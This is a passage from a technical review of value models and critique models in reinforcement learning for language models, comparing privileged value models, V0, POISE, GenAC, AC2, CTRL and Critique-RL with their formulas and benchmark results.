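| Grading rubric | Yes | It existed before the response |
| Other responses to the same prompt, with their rewards | Yes | The actor sampled them independently |
| The response's own later tokens | No | They follow from the current token |
| The response's own reward | No | It depends on every token |
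| Later feedback on the response from a checker or an environment | No | It reacts to what the actor wrote |

Suppose we break the condition by letting the value model also read the token the actor has just chosen, and it predicts perfectly. Its prediction is then the action value $Q^\pi(s_t, y_t)$, so the advantage $R - Q^\pi(s_t, y_t)$ averages zero for every possible token and the actor learns nothing. A value model that reads the response's own reward does the same harm, but it can look excellent because its explained variance can be 1.

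The leave-one-out average passes the test. Venkatraman and colleagues point out that it is itself a privileged value model, one that needs no training and reads only the other responses' rewards. (Their TETHER method mixes this average with a learned value model's predictions.)

Self-distillation is another way to use privileged information. The language model receives the extra facts and acts as a teacher, and the actor learns to match the teacher's token probabilities. This changes the objective, and the teacher may favour reasoning that the actor can't reproduce without those facts. A privileged value model at $\lambda = 1$ doesn't change the objective, but unlike a self-distillation teacher, it can't use a checker's comments on the finished response.

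### What an ideal predictor would gain

More information can't make the best possible prediction worse:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - \mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t, z_t])^2\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[(R - \mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t])^2\big].$$

For example, an actor might talk to a simulated customer who is secretly either cooperative or difficult, with equal probability. The actor succeeds 90% of the time with cooperative customers and 10% with difficult ones, and nothing in the conversation so far shows which type this customer is. If the value model isn't given the customer's type, its best prediction is 0.5 and the mean square of the advantage is 0.25. If it is given the type, its best predictions are 0.9 and 0.1, and the mean square falls to 0.09.

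The inequality applies to ideal predictors, but Venkatraman and colleagues warn that a real network benefits only if it learns to use the information. Too much extra context might make its predictions worse.

The two sides of the inequality are equal for the kinds of information researchers have mostly tried. The prompt already determines the reference answer, so, as Qi and colleagues note, showing the answer to the value model doesn't change the ideal value. Other responses to the prompt don't change it either, because for a given actor and prompt they are independent of the response being evaluated. They would not improve a predictor that already had the actor's true success rate. Any benefit in practice must come from making the value easier for a limited network to learn.

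### Tests on puzzles and programs

Venkatraman and colleagues compared three baselines: the group mean, an ordinary value model and a privileged one. The actor was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Task | What the actor does | Privileged information | Responses per prompt | Updates | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym | Solves generated puzzles | Correct answer | 1 or 8 | 800 | 2 |
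| CodeIO | Predicts a program's output from its input, or a possible input from its output | The three other responses and their rewards | 4 | 650 | 3 |
| Sudoku | Fills in one cell per turn | Solved grid | 4 | 600 | 3 |

Both value models started as copies of the actor, received 20 updates before the actor began to learn, and used the same training settings and hardware. Because $\lambda = 1$ for both the targets and the advantages, the extra information could help the actor only by making its updates less noisy.

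The privileged value model produced the highest training reward in all four settings. On Reasoning Gym with one response per prompt, where no group mean exists, the two value models improved at similar rates until the ordinary one levelled off. With eight responses, both beat the group mean by similar amounts. On CodeIO, the ordinary value model did slightly worse than the group mean, while the privileged one did better than both, and its lead grew as training continued. The ordinary value model also did worse than the group mean on Sudoku, where the privileged one gave its largest gain.

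Explained variance followed the same pattern. It was higher with privileged information in every setting, and the gain was smallest on Reasoning Gym with eight responses and largest on Sudoku. This is consistent with better predictions causing the higher rewards, although four settings are too few to establish a correlation.

Venkatraman and colleagues suggest that Sudoku gained most because its value model has to judge whether any valid solution still fits a half-filled grid, in runs that can last 32,768 tokens. An ordinary value model has to solve much of the puzzle to do this. A value model given the solved grid can compare the filled cells with the correct ones. The puzzle already implies its solution, so the solved grid helps only because the network can't easily derive it.

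Each run with a value model used two more eight-GPU machines than the matching group-mean run, which used two to four machines in total, so the comparison is not at equal compute. The results are also rewards on the training tasks, so they don't measure whether the actor's gains carry over to other problems.

### Faster learning and earlier overfitting

Qi and colleagues ran a small test on maths problems that the actor could already solve, giving the reference answer to the value model but not the actor. Training reward rose faster and more steadily, and explained variance was higher. They also measured accuracy on other problems, from AIME 2025, where it rose faster at first but peaked earlier and then declined.

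The actor never receives the reference answer, so it can't have copied it. A likelier explanation is that better advantages let the actor fit the training problems sooner and therefore start overfitting sooner. The test makes overfitting likely in any case, because the actor attempted every problem about a thousand times. Accuracy also peaked and then declined in a run with the same λ but no reference answer.

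On the larger set of about 40,300 problems, giving the value model the reference answer sped up training, raised explained variance and improved AIME accuracy. Official solutions gave a modest improvement, even though only about 7,300 of the problems had one. Whether privileged information helps on new problems may therefore depend on how often problems repeat during the actor's training.

Qi and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on open-ended prompts, with a second language model grading each response against a rubric written for that prompt. Showing the rubric to the value model raised explained variance, but unlike in the puzzle experiments, the actor's reward didn't improve. They suggest that the task may have been too simple for the extra accuracy to matter.

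### A record of the actor's successes and failures

The same text can have different values for different actors, and the text may not show which actor will finish it. In an example from *V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a 4-billion-parameter model both began solving a problem about complex numbers correctly, in almost identical text, but only the larger one reached the right answer.

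An ordinary value model absorbs the actor's ability into its weights, which is why it needs constant retraining. V0 receives a description of that ability as input instead. The description is a list of 256 prompts that the actor has already attempted, each marked as a success or a failure:

$$V_0(x, C_\pi) \approx \Pr(R = 1 \mid x, C_\pi), \qquad C_\pi = \{(x_i, r_i)\}_{i=1}^{256}.$$

The prediction takes three steps.

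1. A frozen 0.6-billion-parameter embedding model turns each prompt into a vector.
2. A small trained adapter converts each vector into about 1,000 features, arranged like the columns of a table.
3. TabPFN, a network pretrained to fill in missing labels in tables, reads the 256 labelled rows and predicts the label of the new one.

When the actor changes, the program supplies a newer list and leaves V0's weights alone.

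Strong actors succeed on most prompts, so V0 can reduce its loss by predicting the actor's overall success rate and ignoring the new prompt. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a ranking loss, which trains V0 to score a prompt the actor solved higher than one it failed. Anything that raises both scores equally, such as the actor's overall success rate, doesn't change this loss. The ranking loss has a weight of one quarter and ordinary cross-entropy has three quarters. On new prompts, the AUC for telling solved from failed prompts was 0.705 with both losses, 0.686 with cross-entropy alone and 0.578 with ranking alone.

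Zhang and colleagues compared V0 with a value model that they kept retraining, using checkpoints from three GRPO runs. The table gives the AUC within each checkpoint. Prompts in the first pair of columns could also appear in training data from earlier checkpoints, while those in the second pair never did.

| Actor | V0 | Retrained value model | V0, new prompts | Retrained value model, new prompts |
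|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.913 | 0.840 | 0.710 | 0.560 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.904 | 0.898 | 0.689 | 0.512 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.879 | 0.830 | 0.693 | 0.527 |

Much of the accuracy in the first pair of columns seems to come from earlier exposure to the same prompts. A fairer figure for V0 on new prompts is about 0.7, which is useful but far from precise. The retrained value model did little better than guessing on new prompts, perhaps partly because its training made five passes over a few hundred examples at each checkpoint, which encourages memorization.

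V0 also needs a long record. With 128 past attempts its AUC was only 0.589, and with 512 it was 0.733.

Running V0 on eight prompts takes about 600 milliseconds, and during training the list can come from the previous step's responses. Building V0 took much more computation, because Zhang and colleagues saved roughly 247 checkpoints from each of the three runs and generated more than 10,000 extra responses from each checkpoint, or over seven million in total. That much computation is worthwhile only if many later projects reuse the model.

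They used V0 to decide how many responses GRPO should sample for each prompt. If the actor solves a prompt with probability $p$, their measure of the usefulness of $B$ responses is

$$U(B, p) = B(1-p)\big[1 - (1-p)^{B-1}\big].$$

This is the expected number of wrong responses, not counting groups where every response is wrong. With 16 responses, it is 8.0 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.8 at $p = 0.95$, so prompts the actor has mastered get few wrong responses. The comparison method used the same formula but took $p$ from the previous pass through the data.

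| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 23 | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, equal allocation | 41.0% | 31.9% | 85.8% | 89.3% | 54.5% |
| Allocation from past success rates | 44.6% | 36.0% | 87.0% | 90.9% | 55.0% |
| Allocation from V0 | 50.2% | 36.6% | 89.8% | 90.4% | 56.3% |

Both kinds of allocation beat equal shares. V0's advantage over past success rates is less certain, because it was 5.6 points on AIME 2024 but only 0.6 on AIME 2025, and both tests are small.

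These runs don't test V0 as a baseline, because GRPO still used the group mean. V0 predicts success from the initial prompt alone, so it could replace the group mean but can't show where a response went wrong. A generative value model can receive a similar description of the actor in its prompt and use it to evaluate partial responses.

### Reading the actor's hidden states

The actor's hidden states, the vectors it computes at each token, may already contain an estimate of how likely it is to succeed. Earlier work found that a language model's hidden states reflect how hard a problem is for that model and whether its answer is correct. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) builds on these findings with POISE, a method that estimates the value of a prompt using a linear regression on the hidden states.

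For Qwen3-4B, POISE's regression takes 5,123 inputs: the average hidden state over the last 10 tokens of the prompt, the same average over the last 10 tokens of the reasoning, and three measures of the actor's uncertainty while writing. The actor already computes the hidden states in preparation for its update, so POISE needs no extra pass through a large model.

These inputs come from a finished response, so using them as a baseline for that same response would break the independence condition. POISE avoids this by sampling two responses to each prompt and exchanging their baselines. If $\phi^{(1)}$ and $\phi^{(2)}$ are the two sets of inputs and $g$ is the regression, then

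$$A^{(1)} = R^{(1)} - g(\phi^{(2)}), \qquad A^{(2)} = R^{(2)} - g(\phi^{(1)}).$$

The program also exchanges the training labels in the same way, so the regression learns to predict the *other* response's reward. It therefore has to estimate how likely the actor is to solve the prompt, rather than whether the response it is given is right. The program computes the baselines before refitting the regression on the new batch and a buffer of recent batches.

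An ablation on maths problems shows how much the exchange matters. Scores are averages over seven benchmarks.

| Method | Responses per prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 25.8% |
| Regression on the same response's states | 1 | 40.7% |
| Regression on the prompt's states only | 1 | 47.5% |
| PPO with a full-size value model | 1 | 49.3% |
| POISE | 2 | 50.1% |

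The most informative comparison is between the two single-response regressions, where adding information from the response itself lowered accuracy by 6.8 points, even though that information is more predictive of the outcome. This drop is expected when the independence condition is violated. POISE beats PPO by only 0.8 points, so the better argument for it is that it gets a similar result without a second large model.

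Sampling two responses per prompt instead of eight has a benefit of its own. Suppose a batch has room for $B$ responses, with $m$ for each prompt. Choi and colleagues show that the covariance of the gradient estimate is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat g) = \frac{1}{B}\Sigma_w + \frac{m}{B}\Sigma_b,$$

where $\Sigma_w$ is the variation between responses to one prompt and $\Sigma_b$ is the variation between prompts. Going from eight responses to two cuts the second term to a quarter, because the batch covers four times as many prompts. The formula assumes an equally good baseline in both cases. A group mean over two responses is a poor baseline, and the regression is meant to make up for that.

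The main experiments trained two models on 92,000 automatically checked prompts in six areas, including maths, code and logic. Each method had the same compute budget. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, used eight responses per prompt, and the leave-one-out method used two. The scores are averages over 17 benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Leave-one-out | DAPO | POISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 50.2 | 56.4 | 56.8 | 58.1 |
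| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-DPO | 34.8 | 48.3 | 48.0 | 49.9 |

The leave-one-out runs differ from POISE only in using the other response's actual reward as the baseline, so POISE's gain over them of about 1.6 points on each model measures the effect of the regression. Every 40 steps, Choi and colleagues compared the regression's predictions with the average reward of eight fresh responses per prompt, and neither the error nor the correlation got worse as the actor changed.

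In separate tests on fixed actors, the regression was often more accurate than a trained value model as large as the actor. That comparison favours the regression because it had access to a finished response, while the value model had only the prompt.

POISE gives every token in a response the same baseline, so like V0 it can't assign credit to individual steps. A regression on the hidden state at each token might do this, and it wouldn't need a second response, because the hidden state depends only on the text up to that token. Choi and colleagues leave token-level values to future work. They also trained POISE only on automatically checked rewards, and it remains unknown whether hidden states predict the noisier scores of a rubric or a reward model equally well.

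## Does a value model predict better if it reasons in text first?

The value models described so far read a prefix and immediately output a prediction. This can be hard, because the right prediction may depend on calculations that the actor hasn't written yet. A generative value model writes out its reasoning before stating its prediction as text. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues propose one called Generative Actor-Critic, or GenAC. They argue that scalar value models, which output a single number directly, are inaccurate partly because one pass through a network can't compute some values, however long it trains.

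### The argument from computational complexity

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all tokens in parallel, so a longer input requires more computation but no more sequential steps. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that a transformer can therefore compute only functions in a class called TC⁰, provided that its numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. TC⁰ consists of the functions computable by logic circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size that can include majority-vote gates. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without written reasoning in this class.

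Some problems appear to need many steps in sequence. The standard example is computing the output of a logic circuit, where each gate's output can depend on the results of earlier gates. This problem is P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in P, the class solvable in polynomial time. If TC⁰ contained it, TC⁰ would contain all of P. Most computer scientists doubt that, but nobody has ruled it out.

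*Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) turns this problem into a decision process. The state holds a circuit and a list of the gate outputs known so far. Each action picks a gate, and the environment fills in its output if its inputs are known. The reward is 1 if the circuit's final output is 1. A policy can act well simply by picking any gate with known inputs. Predicting the reward from the start is much harder, because the value there equals the circuit's output and getting it right requires evaluating the whole circuit. Unless TC⁰ equals P, no network of fixed depth and polynomial size can get this value right for every circuit.

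Written reasoning removes the obstacle because each new token can depend on the tokens before it. A transformer can work out one gate, write down the result and read it back for the next gate. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer of fixed depth can reproduce a circuit of polynomial size $T$ by writing $T$ tokens. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that transformers with polynomially many tokens can solve exactly the problems in P. The extra power comes from the additional sequential steps, and *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reviews results in which networks gain similar power by running the same layers in a loop, without writing anything.

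### What the argument leaves open

Feng and Zhong's theorem concerns the value of the best possible policy, while a value model predicts the value of the current actor. The theorem still applies to some actors, because the best policy is itself a possible actor. But other actors may have values that are even harder to compute. Suppose an actor guesses $n$ random bits and earns a reward of 1 if they satisfy a logical formula. Its value is the share of all $2^n$ guesses that satisfy the formula. Counting those is, as far as anyone knows, harder than any problem in P, so even polynomially long reasoning wouldn't give the exact value.

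The theorem rules out a one-pass network that is right about every circuit of every size, but a value model doesn't have to be exact. A one-pass model could still have a small average error on the prefixes an actor actually writes. Yang and colleagues conclude in their survey that scalar value models have clearly helped on long reasoning tasks.

GenAC's reasoning is also short: its value model writes about 300 tokens, and at most 1,024, to judge responses of up to 8,192 tokens. In theory, reasoning helps little if its length grows only logarithmically with the input. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that their argument requires polynomial growth, which no practical token limit allows.

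The circuit example also suggests that a one-pass value model should make its largest errors near the start of a response. The prediction gets easier as the list of gate outputs fills up, and at the last step the value reduces to the reward. But on maths problems, Kazemnejad and colleagues found that the errors of PPO's value networks grew towards the end. This may be because the circuit's reward is visible in its final state, while judging a finished maths solution without the reference answer can take many more steps.

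Finally, at least part of the inaccuracy of scalar value models must come from training, because changes to training have reduced their errors without adding sequential computation. These changes include bounded outputs, categorical outputs such as those in *Start Classifying*, and fewer training positions per response.

### An experiment with one fixed actor

Shan and colleagues tested their argument by fitting value models to a fixed actor, Qwen3-8B-Base. They took one of its solutions to each of 1,024 maths problems, cut these into 14,190 prefixes, and estimated the value of each prefix from 16 continuations. They then trained scalar and generative value models on other problems, in sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with ten random seeds per size. They scored each model by its mean squared error against the estimated values.

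The scalar models' error barely changed with size, and at every size it varied sharply from seed to seed. The generative models had a lower error at every size, and their error fell steadily as they got larger and varied much less between seeds. Shan and colleagues had tuned the learning rate and the amount of training for each scalar model but used one setting for all the generative ones, so more careful tuning doesn't explain the generative models' lower error.

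They had predicted that size would make little difference to the scalar models, but the theorem doesn't strictly imply this, because a larger network inside TC⁰ can still be more accurate on average. The variation between seeds is also some evidence against their explanation. If the architecture's computing power set the error, runs with the same architecture should all end with similar errors. The large differences between them suggest that training often doesn't find the most accurate function the network could represent.

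The experiment also changes several things at once. The generative model had three advantages that the scalar model lacked: a description of the actor in its input, training on examples written by GPT-5, and outputs limited to between 0 and 1.

### Describing the actor in the prompt

A generative value model keeps the ordinary output layer of a language model, so its developers can give it instructions. GenAC's prompt contains the problem and the partial solution. It also states the size of the model writing the solution and that model's average success rate, which is 0.29 in the paper's example. The instructions ask the value model to do the following:

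1. Assess how hard the problem is.
2. Infer the actor's ability from what it has written.
3. Look for progress, errors or confusion.
4. Estimate the chance that the actor will succeed.
5. Answer with an integer from 0 to 10.

The program divides the answer by 10. Rounding to tenths adds at most 0.0025 to the expected squared error, which is small compared with the errors below.

Shan and colleagues call this description in-context conditioning. During reinforcement learning, the success rate in the prompt is a running average of recent rewards, so the value model has some information about the actor's progress before its own weights have changed. V0's list of past successes and failures serves the same purpose.

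The table shows the mean squared error with and without the description.

| Value model | With description | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted only | 0.129 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, prompted only | 0.299 | 0.308 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base after imitating GPT-5 | 0.137 | 0.164 |
| The same model after reinforcement learning | 0.051 | 0.058 |

Answering 5 every time would give an error of at most 0.25, so the untrained Qwen model is less accurate than a constant answer. GPT-5 does far better, but its error is still 2.5 times that of the trained 8-billion-parameter model. GPT-5 may well be able to solve the problem itself, but that doesn't show how often a much weaker model will.

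### Three stages of training

The first stage is imitation. Shan and colleagues took one response to each of 12,800 problems, cut it at a random point, and asked GPT-5 to evaluate the prefix using the prompt above. They then trained the value model to reproduce GPT-5's reasoning and answers, without filtering the examples, because the aim was to teach a format and a reasonable length rather than accurate values. When they skipped this stage, reinforcement learning still reduced the error to 0.056, but the length of the reasoning fluctuated a lot.

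The second stage pretrains the value model on a frozen actor, as in VC-PPO, but uses reinforcement learning. The value model reads a prefix, writes its reasoning and a prediction, and gets a reward based on how close the prediction is to the observed outcome. This stage took 100 steps and produced most of the accuracy.

The third stage trains both models together for 200 steps. In each step, the actor writes eight responses to each of 128 problems. The program splits the responses at full stops and line breaks into segments of about 120 tokens. The value model makes one prediction per segment, which applies to all the segment's tokens. It makes no prediction for the bare prompt, because the mean reward of the eight responses already provides one. PPO then updates the actor with $\lambda = 1$, and the value model continues to train on the same reward as before.

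Because the reasoning is sampled, the value model can predict different values for the same prefix. This makes the baseline noisier but doesn't bias the actor's update, by the independence condition given earlier.

### A reward for stating the true probability

A scalar value model can train directly on squared error, because its output is a smooth function of its weights. A number written as text isn't, so GenAC turns the squared error into a reward. If the response earned $r$ and the value model predicted $v$, the value model earns

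$$R_v = 1 - (r - v)^2,$$

or 0 if the program can't find a number in its answer.

Suppose the actor succeeds from this prefix with probability $p$. The outcome is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R_v] = 1 - p(1-v)^2 - (1-p)v^2 = 1 - p(1-p) - (v-p)^2.$$

Only the last term depends on the prediction, and it is smallest when $v = p$. The value model's expected reward is therefore highest when it predicts the true probability, even though its training data contain only successes and failures.

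The square is essential. With the absolute difference instead, the expected reward would be

$$\mathbb{E}\big[1 - |r - v|\big] = 1 - p(1-v) - (1-p)v = (1-p) + (2p-1)v.$$

This is a straight line in $v$, so the best prediction is at one end of the range, 0 if $p$ is below a half and 1 if it is above. The table gives the expected rewards for $p = 0.3$.

| Prediction | Squared difference | Absolute difference |
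|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | **0.70** |
| 0.3 | **0.79** | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A value model trained with the absolute difference would predict either 0 or 1 for every prefix. For this prefix it would predict 0, which gives the same advantages as having no baseline.

The squared reward gives a weak signal for small errors. At $p = 0.3$, predicting 0.3 earns only 0.04 more on average than predicting 0.5, while the reward for predicting 0.3 is either 0.91 or 0.51, depending on whether the response failed or succeeded. The value model needs many examples to learn from an average difference that small. GenAC's pseudocode also multiplies the value model's update by this raw reward without subtracting a baseline, so the value model trains without the noise reduction that its own predictions provide for the actor.

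### Accuracy against a trained scalar model

The comparison with GPT-5 overstates the gain, because GPT-5 had no training on this actor. On problems like those used in training, a trained scalar model had an error of 0.0666 and GenAC's value model had an error of 0.0531, which is 20% lower. Both errors are measured against averages over 16 continuations, and the noise in those averages adds the same amount to each error, at most about 0.016. Without this noise, the reduction would be between 20% and 26%.

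Much of that gain may come from the description of the actor in the prompt. Removing it raised the generative model's error by 0.007, about half of its lead over the scalar model. A scalar model could read the same description, but Shan and colleagues don't report testing this.

The lead was larger on problems unlike the training data. Error fell from 0.131 to 0.080 on MATH-500, from 0.052 to 0.025 on AIME 2024, and from 0.058 to 0.030 on the science questions of GPQA. This is better evidence than the first comparison that reasoning helps, because having the same description of the actor in every prompt is unlikely to explain a larger lead on unfamiliar problems.

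Shan and colleagues also ran the ranking test described earlier, with two, four or eight candidate segments.

| Candidates | Guessing | Scalar | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25.0% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The generative model leads by 10 to 13 points throughout. Neither model is close to reliable, but some misses are unavoidable because 32 continuations per candidate aren't always enough to identify the best one. The scalar model did clearly better than guessing, whereas the value networks that Kazemnejad and colleagues tested did not do so for most of their training. However, the two tests used different actors and problems.

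In one example from the paper, the actor looks for the point where two curves have parallel tangents. GenAC's prediction falls from 0.6 after a correct start to 0.1 after the actor wrongly dismisses a valid solution, and its written reasoning identifies the mistake. A scalar value model's prediction can drop similarly, but without an explanation.

### A small gain for the actor at twice the cost

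With GenAC's generative value model, the actor averaged 51.90% on six maths benchmarks. VC-PPO, which uses a pretrained scalar value model, reached 50.39%, and GRPO reached 50.22%. All the actors started from Qwen3-8B-Base and trained for 200 steps. GenAC's lead grew during the second half of training.

Shan and colleagues later ran the two comparison methods twice more with different seeds, but they report only one run of GenAC.

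| Method | First run | Mean of three runs | Computation per step, PPO = 1 | Total computation, GRPO = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.22% | 49.96% | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| VC-PPO | 50.39% | 50.85% | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| GenAC | 51.90% | – | 2.1 | 4.5 |

GenAC scored 1.05 points above the mean of VC-PPO's three runs and 0.67 above the best of them. VC-PPO's runs differ by up to 0.84 points, so a second GenAC run could easily shrink the gap. The gain is concentrated in two benchmarks, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. On the other four, GenAC averaged 51.7% and VC-PPO averaged 51.9%.

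GenAC takes an estimated 2.1 times as much computation as PPO because the value model writes about 300 tokens for every 120 that the actor writes. The value model evaluates about 17 prefixes of the average response, but the estimate counts the response's text only once, which assumes that the software reuses its computation on the shared text. The estimate also leaves out the queries to GPT-5.

Shan and colleagues say that faster learning offsets the extra computation, but they compare the methods at the same number of training steps. With the same amount of computation, GRPO could have trained on several times as many responses. This matters because Wei and colleagues found that GRPO can catch up with PPO on longer tasks if its batches are large enough.

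Evaluating a long response at 5 points instead of 33 would reduce GenAC's computation per step from 3.8 times GRPO's to 2.1 times, not far above PPO's 1.8 times. These figures are calculations, and Shan and colleagues haven't tested how much accuracy the actor would lose with fewer evaluations.

### A later value model that answers without reasoning

No one seems to have independently replicated GenAC, and not all newer systems use written reasoning. *S3AC* (2026) uses a scalar value model trained on observed rewards. It also uses that model's predictions from the prompt alone to choose which problems the actor should attempt.

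*Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey et al., 2026) adopts GenAC's text output but drops the reasoning. Its method, AC2, uses one 4-billion-parameter model as both actor and value model. To get a prediction, the program interrupts a proof and prompts the model to predict how much credit the attempt will earn, on a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The prompt includes an instruction not to think, and the answer is limited to four tokens.

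AC2 trains these answers by ordinary next-token prediction and uses the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. This would have the same fault as the absolute-difference reward if each label were a single pass-or-fail outcome, because the most likely label at $p = 0.3$ is 0. AC2 avoids the problem by averaging the outcomes of a group of continuations, normally 16, and rounding the average to get each label.

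Wen and colleagues checked the value model's predictions for 256 prefixes partway through training. The predictions differed from the average credit of 16 full continuations by 0.211 on average. AC2 relies more on predictions made 10,000 tokens later and averaged over each group of continuations, and these were off by only 0.065. That figure understates the value model's error, because in 91 of the 256 groups every continuation had already ended, making the error zero by construction. In groups where the value model scored every continuation, the average error was 0.106.

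These predictions were good enough to help the actor. AC2 reached 20.57% on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-level proof problems, compared with 18.50% for GRPO. It passed GRPO's best score using 2.5 times less compute to generate text, not counting calls to the value model. AC2 also lets the value model read an earlier correct proof when one exists, and it stops many responses early, so the gain can't be attributed entirely to the text output.

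Its errors aren't comparable with GenAC's because the actors, tasks and error measures differ. Training GenAC's value model with the same prompt and labels, but having it answer immediately, would show how much the reasoning itself contributes. Neither paper includes that experiment.

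## Can a critique model be rewarded by how much it helps the actor?

GenAC's value model writes out reasoning, but its reward depends only on the number it ends with. A critique model's comments contain no such number to compare with the outcome. One alternative is to give the comments to the actor and see whether they help:

1. The actor answers a problem $x$ with a first response $y$.
2. The critique model reads both and writes a critique $c$.
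3. The actor reads the critique and writes a revised response $y'$.
4. An automatic check, such as a set of unit tests, scores the revision, and the critique model's reward depends on that score.

The reward can be the final success or the improvement over the first response:

$$r_{\text{final}} = R(y'), \qquad r_{\text{gain}} = R(y') - R(y).$$

If critiques raise the actor's success rate from 0.40 to 0.55, the final-success reward averages 0.55 and the improvement reward averages 0.15. The final-success reward is therefore also higher when the problems are easier. If the actor solves 95% of them with or without help, useless critiques still receive an average final-success reward of 0.95.

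Subtracting the first response's reward, $R(y)$, leaves the critique model's average update unchanged. The first response already exists when the critique model starts writing, so $R(y)$ is a baseline. If the program compares each critique's reward with the mean for several critiques of the same response, $R(y)$ cancels exactly.

### CTRL: critiques of programs

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the final-success reward for programming problems. Its method, CTRL, starts both the actor and the critique model from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and trains only the critique model. The critique model earns a reward of 1 if the revised program passes every test and 0 otherwise. Each critique contains an analysis, suggestions and a verdict of correct or incorrect.

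The critique model first learns by imitation. The untrained model writes critiques using hints from real test runs, such as a failing input with its expected and actual output, and the critique model learns to write the same critiques without the hints. The second stage trains it with GRPO on 18,820 problems, with four initial solutions per problem and eight critiques per solution.

Xie and colleagues tried PPO first, but the value model's predictions were unstable. They suggest that a critique's quality depends on the whole text, which makes it hard to credit any one part. The value model also has to predict how the actor will react to a critique that isn't finished yet.

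The table gives results on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. All figures are percentages of all problems.

| Critiques from | Rounds of revision | Solved | Wrong, then fixed | Correct, then spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one | 0 | 7.88 | – | – |
| Untrained model | 1 | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| Imitation only | 1 | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| CTRL | 1 | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
| CTRL | 2 | 14.18 | 7.27 | 0.97 |
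| CTRL | 3 | 15.15 | 8.12 | 0.85 |
| CTRL | 5 | 16.24 | 9.21 | 0.85 |
| Untrained model | 5 | 9.21 | 3.76 | 2.42 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 12.48 | 7.03 | 2.42 |

The numbers in the last column look small because so few solutions were correct to begin with. CTRL spoiled 0.85 out of 7.88, or about 11% of the correct solutions, while the imitation-only model spoiled 38%. Reinforcement learning added 3.4 points to the imitation-only score, and nearly two thirds of that gain came from spoiling fewer correct solutions rather than fixing more wrong ones.

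Further rounds helped mainly on CodeContests. On LiveCodeBench, the score rose from 30.5% to 33.2% after one round and 33.4% after five. On the easier MBPP+, it rose from 77.8% to 78.8% and then fell to 78.7%.

### Helpful comments with unreliable verdicts

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Critique-RL* that a reward based only on revisions doesn't teach a critique model to tell right answers from wrong ones. They trained 3-billion-parameter critique models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using the two rewards above and a "correction reward". The correction reward is 1 for fixing a wrong answer, 0.2 for keeping a correct one and 0 whenever the revision is wrong.

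The final-success and improvement rewards made the critique model too conservative, so the actor kept its correct answers but fixed few of its wrong ones. The correction reward made the critique model too aggressive, so the actor fixed more wrong answers but also spoiled more correct ones. With each reward, the critique model's verdicts improved for either correct or incorrect first answers and got worse for the other kind.

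A calculation shows how this can happen. The actor solved 66% of these problems unaided. Suppose the critique model can't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, so it recommends either keeping every answer or changing every answer. Suppose also that when it recommends changes, the actor fixes 20% of its wrong answers and spoils 40% of its correct ones.

| Advice | Final-success reward | Correction reward |
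|---|---|---|
| Always keep | **0.66** | 0.132 |
| Always change | 0.46 | **0.147** |

The final-success reward favours never changing the actor's answer, while the correction reward favours always changing it, even though this cuts the actor's accuracy to 46%. To do better than either strategy, a critique model has to recognize wrong answers, which neither reward directly reinforces.

Critique-RL therefore trains in two stages. In the first, the critique model earns a direct reward for its verdict $f(c)$ on the first response:

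$$r_{\text{dis}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f(c) = R(y) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the second, it earns $R(y') + \beta_1 r_{\text{dis}}$, with a KL penalty for drifting away from the first-stage model. Each stage lasts 500 steps and uses leave-one-out baselines. (The paper gives $\beta_1$ as 0.2 in one place and 0.9 in another, so the balance between the two rewards is unclear.)

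These results are for a 7-billion-parameter actor and critique model after one revision. Xi and colleagues retrained CTRL on their own data for the comparison.

| Critique model | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA | Verdicts correct on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 75.7% | 63.4% | – |
| Imitation only | 51.8% | 78.8% | 59.5% | 67.6% |
| CTRL | 53.9% | 81.4% | 65.0% | 71.4% |
| Critique-RL | 58.4% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 85.2% |

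Critique-RL beats CTRL by 3.9 points on average, and its verdicts are much more accurate. During the second stage of training, the rate of spoiled answers fell and the rate of fixed answers rose. Repeating both stages with the 3-billion-parameter model raised its MATH accuracy from 48.6% to 51.0%.

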